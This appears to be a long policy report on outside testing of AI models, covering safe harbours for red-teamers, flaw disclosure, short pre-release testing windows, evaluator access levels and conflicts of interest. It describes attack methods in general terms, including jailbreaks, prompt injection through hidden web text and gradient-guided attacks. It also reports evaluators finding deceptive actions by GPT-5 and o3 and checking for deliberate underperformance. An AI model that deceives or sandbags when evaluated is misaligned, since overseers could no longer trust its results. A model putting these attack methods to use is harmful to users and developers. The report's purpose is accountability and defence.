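Access Now, a digital rights organisation, tried to influence companies from inside the Partnership on AI. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others founded the partnership in 2016, and it brings companies together with academics and nonprofits to agree on good practice. Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership, and that it had not seen the partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

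The letter gives a second reason, which has less to do with independence. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies, but recognised that a body with such varied members would never endorse one. The resignation therefore reflects one member's judgement and was partly a disagreement about policy. But Abdalla and Abdalla quote a similar complaint from another source, that the academic and nonprofit members end up "serving a legitimating function". Access Now lost little by resigning, just a seat at meetings, but an evaluator that stops working with an AI company loses access to the model it was studying.

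### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat result is reason to doubt that professional standards alone will keep an evaluator honest when the assessed company does the hiring. The auditors there were certified, faced rotation and could lose their licences, and they still made up numbers. It would be a mistake to assume an effect of the same size in AI evaluation, though, because METR and similar organisations publish under their own names for expert readers, and a false report would harm them much more than it harmed an obscure firm selling audits for a few hundred dollars. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to behave better in markets with a few well-known names, but they say recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

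The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation than the diagnosis. Random assignment worked because the 42 audit firms in the first year could all do roughly the same job. Few organisations can test a model's safeguards against biological misuse, and an expert in cyberattacks can't stand in for a virologist. Back-checks are also difficult because two honest teams attacking the same filter may get very different results, depending on their skill and luck, whereas two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could still repeat part of the work on the same version of the system with the same number of hours, which would be a crude back-check but probably worth having.

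Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders. If no authority can penalise an AI company for weak safeguards, a more truthful report may only inform the public.

The lessons of the Meta project apply almost unchanged to AI evaluation. Its academics refused Meta's money but still depended on the company, which suggests that pooled funding for AI evaluators may be useful but does not solve the larger problem of access. A legal right to data, like the one the EU has given researchers who study large platforms, addresses that problem more directly. The dispute over the 63 changes is also relevant to testing safeguards, because AI companies constantly update their filters and monitors. An evaluator therefore needs either a frozen version or a dated list of every change made during the test. Company staff may also answer only the exact question asked, so the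 right to search internal records is more useful to an evaluator than a promise of truthful answers.

None of the earlier cases involved findings that were dangerous in themselves. Evaluators can't publish a working jailbreak as freely as a regulator can publish a pollution reading, because the jailbreak could help people misuse the model. The nearest equivalent in the platform cases is users' privacy, which was a real concern but also gave Facebook a reason to refuse requests it may have disliked for other reasons. AI companies can cite security in the same way, and outsiders who haven't seen the material often won't be able to tell whether the reason is good.

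## Testing public models without company permission, 2023 to 2026

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can try to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and publish the results. The tester signs no research contract, and the company has no say over the questions or the write-up. This arrangement gives researchers and civil society groups the most editorial freedom but the least access, because they see only what a customer sees.

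*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders discovered in released systems. For example, safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data. Other researchers removed a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples.

### Bans and legal threats

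A company's usage policy lists what customers must not get its model to produce, and its terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract. A researcher has to break the policy to find out whether a model will write hate speech. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many of the tests that had exposed flaws. The companies could close a tester's account or sue the tester.

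Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects that rely on the same account.

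Evaluators faced the threat of lawsuits more than actual lawsuits. Two American laws give companies possible grounds to sue: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers have faced claims under the first. In the paper's AI example, OpenAI responded to a copyright suit by the New York Times by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The newspaper was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, so its position was rather different from that of a university team studying refusals.

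It is hard to say how much research these risks prevented. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations with other testers, who described choosing tamer attacks (such as on text when images would have been more revealing) or sharing results only with close contacts. They admit that this sample leaves out everyone who gave up before starting. The testers they spoke to would also benefit from the protections the paper proposes. At the October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that examples of deterred research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that advocates didn't have many.

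### The review of seven companies

Longpre and colleagues compared the written policies for seven systems: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They checked whether researchers could reach each system through a programming interface, see more than its final outputs, or apply to a special access programme. They also looked for security bug bounties and any promise not to sue. On enforcement, they checked whether each company explained how it catches violations, gave users a reason when it acted against them, and let them appeal.

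None of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Their promises not to sue mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise is weakest when a finding embarrasses the company, which is when the researcher most needs it. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the review found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

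Companies' policies don't always show how they treat people. Midjourney got credit for its appeals process but also suspended researchers most often. OpenAI's terms forbade a lot, but according to the paper, the company often enforced them loosely.

In March 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*). Many of the companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

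After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise to cover some academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. After the paper came out, Anthropic started a bounty for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that still no major developer had comprehensive protections, and they argued that governments should require safe harbours if companies would not adopt them.

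### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith and follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues drafted a version with a legal part and a technical part.

In the legal part, the company agrees to treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law, to make no claim under Section 1201, and to waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will state that the research was in good faith. In exchange, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers, reports flaws promptly, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who accidentally finds other people's private data must stop, report it and delete any copies.

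Under this proposal, the company can't be the sole judge of good faith. If it sued despite its promise, the researcher could cite the promise in court and show that they had followed the rules. But a company can waive only its own claims, so the researcher could still face criminal charges. This matters most for image and video generators, because in some places it is a crime to produce certain images even as a test.

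The technical part protects researchers' accounts, since a company can ban a researcher without going to court. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own traceable account, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could keep suspending accounts as it does now but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

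Companies already run researcher access programmes, but they choose who takes part from among the applicants, whereas a safe harbour covers anyone who follows the rules, including people the company would never have invited. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps, and say that some applicants never hear back. They attribute this partly to backlogs and small staffs. OpenAI also selects the members of its red-teaming network, commissions their work and decides who gets which job, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Unlike a safe harbour, these programmes provide benefits such as free credits and sometimes deeper access.

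### The worry about bad actors

The obvious objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The company sees only what a user types, and someone who wants help with a weapon may type the same words as someone testing whether the model gives such help.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses the protection, and the company can still enforce its policies against misuse. They also point out that bans do little for safety if they mainly discourage honest testers from studying holes that attackers already use.

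This is a good answer for lawsuits. A breach of contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack, so a company gives up little by promising not to bring one against researchers. It is a weaker answer for account bans, because a ban can stop a dangerous conversation while it is happening, and a review months later can't take back what the model has already told someone. For the riskiest subjects, somebody probably has to vet testers beforehand. If universities did the vetting, the company under test would at least not be choosing its own testers, though Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could undermine this by accepting only a few partner institutions.

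Good faith is also harder to judge in AI than in ordinary software security. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, tells organisations and researchers who disagree about good faith to consult common security research practice. AI testers have fewer shared practices to consult. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that worked.

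### Reporting what testers find

Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher, used to test software for security holes, a job with rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. At the 2024 workshop, he said that when he found flaws in AI models, he more or less wrote a paper and put it online. It was also unclear whom to tell when a flaw affected both the model's developer and every business that had built a product on the model.

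The speakers differed on how far the software rules would apply to AI. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding AI flaws was very similar to finding software flaws. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought AI was harder, because the same prompt can produce different answers and the cause of a harm is difficult to trace.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, adapts the software rules to address some of these problems. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A tester would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the tester would also state how often they appear across relevant prompts. This answers part of Chowdhury's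 objection, because the company can then distinguish a one-off result from a flaw that recurs reliably.

The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone it affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but publishing immediately may expose them all. The center would alert developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies first, and the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time, so no single company could postpone publication indefinitely. The center would need very good security because it would hold working attacks on flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

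The authors include people from Google, Microsoft, universities, bug bounty companies and Humane Intelligence. This suggests that people inside the industry see some value in the idea, though it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

### Public red-teaming events

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and some groups have opened it to the public. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, AI Village (a community of hackers and data scientists), Humane Intelligence and the nonprofit SeedAI let people attack chatbots from several leading companies. Anyone attending could queue for a 50-minute turn at a laptop, and the organisers also brought in community college students. The companies had agreed to supply the models, so participants didn't have to worry about losing their accounts.

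Events like this attract people whom a company's access programme might never select, and they may try things a specialist wouldn't think of, though 50 minutes is very little time for an attack. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argued at the workshop that red teaming works better the more closely it resembles real use, which favours a mixed crowd.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

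In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven that had received subpoenas, all as part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's plan to become a for-profit business. The dispute with the nonprofits concerned their advocacy, not safeguard testing.

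Encode, a group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered papers to Calvin at home. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI's conduct, reproduces the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Most concern Musk, his associates or his bid for OpenAI, but one asks for all of Encode's funding sources and another for all documents and communications about SB 53.

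Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another nonprofit, said that neither he nor his organisation had taken part in the Musk case. OpenAI nevertheless asked for their documents about its restructuring. Johnston said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to about it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said Encode had joined the dispute on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Kwon added that the word "all" was standard language that lawyers on both sides then narrow down, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them. Calvin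 objected to handing over private communications and said OpenAI never replied. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk, as Encode had filed a brief in the case. It fits the SB 53 request poorly, because that request also covered documents unrelated to Musk. A safe harbour would not have helped either group, because it stops a company from suing over a test but does not limit what the company can demand from outsiders in a different lawsuit. A small nonprofit that both tests models and campaigns for regulation also has to allow for the cost of such demands.

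### What companies offered in 2026

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. This is close to the legal part of what Longpre and colleagues had asked for. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any AI developer that had adopted the new terms.

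OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for ways to hijack OpenAI's agents, such as hidden text on a web page that makes an agent leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts ways to evade account bans, an access safeguard. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

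OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, OpenAI chooses among them, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend in biology, but OpenAI's open programme excludes jailbreaks, the most direct test of a model's refusals, and the company pays for this test through a programme whose testers it picks and binds to confidentiality.

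Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, covers people who test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need to prove it exists. They must not reveal the flaw to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Klyman and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, Google and Meta offered legal protection only for security research.

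### What public testing cannot show

When a public chatbot refuses a request, the tester usually can't tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model itself declined to answer, or the website cut off the answer.

The tester also can't stop the company from updating the system during a study. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous work often requires a fixed version of the model, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and a copy from before its safety training. Companies with closed models rarely provide these.

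Many researchers test models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2, because they can run them on their own computers, where the model stays the same and there is no account to lose. But the download doesn't include the filters, account monitoring and bans that a company uses on its hosted product, so researchers learn little about those safeguards from these tests.

A jailbreak that works on the public product is strong evidence that the safeguards had a flaw that day, whoever found it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, especially if the tester feared a ban. Testers using the public product also can't test a company's internal monitoring of its own agents, and they can't start until the model is released, when attackers can use it too.

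## Testing unreleased models by invitation, 2023 to 2025

Outsiders can test a model before its public release only if the company invites them. The Financial Times (2023) reported that OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 over six months before launching it in March 2023. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI blocked such answers before the wider release.

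Invitations were irregular at first. In May 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. By April 2025, when it released its o3 model, OpenAI was inviting several groups at once. METR tested how well o3 worked on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills, and the American and British government institutes ran their own tests.

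### From invitation to publication

The company chose which evaluators to invite, and in the United States and Britain it could invite none. Those invited then signed a non-disclosure agreement. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 makes the agreement's own terms confidential, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission to disclose them. OpenAI's right to approve publications extends to results from unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. Evaluators often received an earlier version than the one released, so they still needed approval to publish their results after the launch.

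Next the company gave the evaluator access, usually over the internet, to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Some evaluators also got the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before answering), a version with fewer safeguards, or a promise that the company would not store their prompts.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, gives the dates for a two-week test. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November. The next day it received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model. OpenAI provided a second checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November it told METR that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November it said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should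 ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. Projecting this forward, METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through self-directed action in the next six months if trends held. That conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI, which METR summarized in print but said it had not verified. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

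OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still thought it reasonable for developers to check such reports for secrets. After a similar review of METR's GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed: details of the questions to OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

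Finally, the company summarised the results in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for o3, OpenAI labels the METR section as its own summary of METR's report. Readers could check that summary against the report, which METR had published separately, but when an evaluator publishes nothing, readers have only the company's account.

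### OpenAI's three forms of assessment

OpenAI describes three kinds of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, such as METR's, in which the evaluator uses its own methods to study an open question about the model.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's tests without repeating them. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model it planned to release for anyone to download. Its staff had trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what an attacker might achieve in biology or hacking. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with reviewers. It changed the process in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

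OpenAI calls the third kind subject-matter expert probing. Specialists in biology tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and rated, through surveys, how much its advice would help a novice. OpenAI used the ratings in its own assessment and decided what they meant for the launch.

OpenAI counts red teaming separately. According to its GPT-5 system card, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on red teaming, an average of roughly twelve hours each. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing the connections between ChatGPT and other services for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a document. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on the rest. This is probably the clearest case from 2025 of invited testers improving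 a safeguard before the public used it.

Payment can be money or credits for using OpenAI's models. METR refuses money for its evaluations but accepts model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### The industry's case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. Confirmation checks whether the company ran its tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness work tests the same safety claims by different methods, including attacks on safeguards. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the company lacks.

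The Forum argues that developers should match outside evaluation to the risk. Checking specific results may be enough for a model far below a dangerous level of capability, while a model near that level might also need independent methods. For example, if a company's own test puts a model just below the threshold, an outsider could repeat that test. This approach is sensible because, according to the Forum, few organisations can do the work.

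The report also describes what each method misses. A methodology review can't catch mistakes made while running a test. A review of the company's whole safety argument, the kind METR began doing for Anthropic in 2025, relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, but the safeguards may work differently under stress.

The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. It also allows a company's own employees to carry out an "open-ended assessment" if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Such employees may find real problems, but they aren't outside evaluators. Supplementation is also mostly help with the company's own testing. A company that lists every outside specialist it hired may therefore overstate how much independent checking took place.

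### What the British institute needs

As a tester, AISI wants control over the safeguards and access to a model without refusal training. It also wants to be able to fine-tune the model, because extra training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

AISI says its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the tests find something worrying, AISI adds manual work and some expert attacks, which take another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments of capabilities or safeguards can take several weeks. An evaluator with seven days can therefore do little more than the automated tests, which AISI says should not support strong claims on their own.

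To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but says nobody yet knows how to tell whether two models are similar enough. It also thinks the science is too young for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

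Unlike a university or a nonprofit, a government institute such as AISI can use secret information about threats. Its findings can inform ministers and officials even if the public never reads them, whereas a university team that can't publish has little other way to influence anyone. AISI handles company secrets under existing government security procedures, while a small nonprofit would have to create its own. But AISI needs the companies' cooperation for early access, and it describes itself as a "constructive partner" to them. That may be the right way to get safeguards fixed, though it gives the institute a reason to preserve the relationship.

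### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the story cited eight people familiar with the matter. By comparison, GPT-4 was tested for six months, and some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months, according to Windows Central. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that the story's description wasn't "very fair".

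The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the six months covered GPT-4's whole testing period, so individual testers may have had less time. Published records do show many short testing periods. The table below draws on system cards, METR's reports and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with Claude and spot-checked. It leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed.

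| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo, AISI | less than a week |
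| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |

METR had more time to test GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so testing windows did not shrink steadily. Anthropic's windows were as short as OpenAI's. None of these windows clearly reached the 20 business days that the EU's 2025 code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators said that a lack of time limited their work. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities. Small improvements to the software through which the model used its tools had raised its performance substantially, so more time might have raised it further. For GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI's system card calls "quick experiments", using software tuned for a different model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test...* quotes METR as saying that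 it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort could bring higher scores. A later clarification, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, adds that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1.

Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. Anthropic at least disclosed this. If it had only listed Apollo among its testers, readers might have assumed that Apollo was satisfied.

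Access to a model's reasoning can matter as much as time. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately underperforming but, according to OpenAI's card, the outputs might not have revealed such behaviour. With GPT-5, METR could also examine the model's reasoning in some tests, and OpenAI answered its background questions. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this wider access had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. Apollo, which was given limited access to GPT-5's reasoning, found deceptive actions in about 4% of its test runs, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of a test, so Apollo couldn't easily tell whether it was behaving honestly or only because it was being tested.

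More testing time before release would not address risks that arise earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI company may use a powerful model internally for weeks before selling it, and someone could steal it during that time. According to the GPT-5 card, METR thought that if it had found serious risks of this kind, the best time to add protections would already have passed. METR wanted assessments before or during training, with some margin for further improvements.

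OpenAI widened access further. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails, though OpenAI still had to approve the text. A month later, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks and shared a capped connection with others. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary arrangement, saying "you have to stay on their good side."

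### The funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the set and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't acknowledge OpenAI's support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had achieved a record score of about 25%. According to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's involvement only when it became public.

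Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch then disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them, said it would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI, and promised future contributors clearer information about funding and data access from the start.

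Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and scored it at about 10%. The lower score isn't good evidence that OpenAI cheated. Epoch used a newer version of the problem set and said OpenAI might have used better software or more computing power. GizmoTechGuru notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch published its score even though it was unfavorable to its funder.

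FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so the dispute is not evidence about any company's safeguards, but it shows how a confidentiality clause can hide a conflict of interest from the people best placed to object. Some of the mathematicians might have declined to take part, or asked for a larger set of secret problems, if they had known who was paying.

### Damaged findings and narrower ones

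Short testing windows weakened reassuring results the most. When testers with two days fail to break a safeguard, or measure a low level of capability, the company may have learned only that two days wasn't long enough. METR, for example, could not put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, which a decision about safety required. Missing reasoning traces similarly weakened the search for deliberate underperformance.

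The unverified assurances mostly narrowed METR's findings from "this model is low-risk" to "this model is low-risk if what OpenAI told us is true". The second claim is weaker but honest, because METR published the condition. The redactions that Sato listed seem to have removed some detail without changing the result.

OpenAI's power to approve publications is harder to judge. METR says that this power didn't alter its conclusions, and there is no good reason to doubt it. But an evaluator whose conclusion OpenAI had blocked could not have said so without permission, so readers can't tell from the published reports how often that happened, if it ever did. Secrecy about FrontierMath's funding damaged trust in a benchmark that may have been sound, and Epoch could have avoided most of that damage by insisting on one sentence of disclosure in November 2024.

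## Levels of access and the protection of secrets, 2024 to 2026

METR learned more from testing GPT-5 than from earlier models, partly because OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning. Evaluators learn more about a safeguard when they have deeper access, but that access also exposes more of the company's secrets. Since 2024, researchers have tried to work out how much access evaluators need and how to protect those secrets.

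### The case against black-box audits

An evaluator with black-box access can send a system requests and read its answers, but can't see how it works inside. In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced models had little more than this. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

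Black-box testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. Because they can't distinguish the effects of a filter from those of the model behind it, they also can't tell the company which part to repair.

With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, including gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. An attack program can use gradients to search for inputs that cause a failure, instead of trying inputs at random. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an openly available model, and then tried them on the closed ones. White-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

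Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. This matters a lot for safeguards, because even with full access to a model's weights, an evaluator can't tell whether anyone reads the alerts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it reveals how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Both papers leave room for stronger access in some cases, so they disagree less than it seems. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for companies and would benefit from deeper access. On the other side, Google lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better checks than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

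A black-box attack is a fair test of a filter on a public chatbot, because most attackers have no deeper access. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about claims that a safeguard has no serious weaknesses, because a failed attack from outside is not enough to support such claims.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a common vocabulary for describing the access evaluators get. Their taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. It combines the three into Access Levels 1 to 3, each of which includes everything in the level below.

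| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Topics covered in training, the system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, how the filters are built and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each word, the filters' response to each request | Settings of the deployed system, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
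| 3 | Internal states and gradients, fully customised fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, design of the agent software, full test reports, filter thresholds, prompts used in safety training, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

At Level 1, an evaluator can measure how much protection a filter adds by switching it off and repeating the test. At Level 2, the evaluator also sees the filter's decision on each request, which helps in looking for requests that barely get through. At Level 3, the evaluator can attack the filter directly and check which attacks the company prepared for.

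The possible damage from a leak also grows with each level. Someone who misuses a Level 1 account could get harmful answers from the helpful-only model. Attackers could use Level 2 records to find the filter's weak points, and the word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, as Nicholas Carlini and co-authors demonstrated in 2024. In the worst case, Level 3 access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model.

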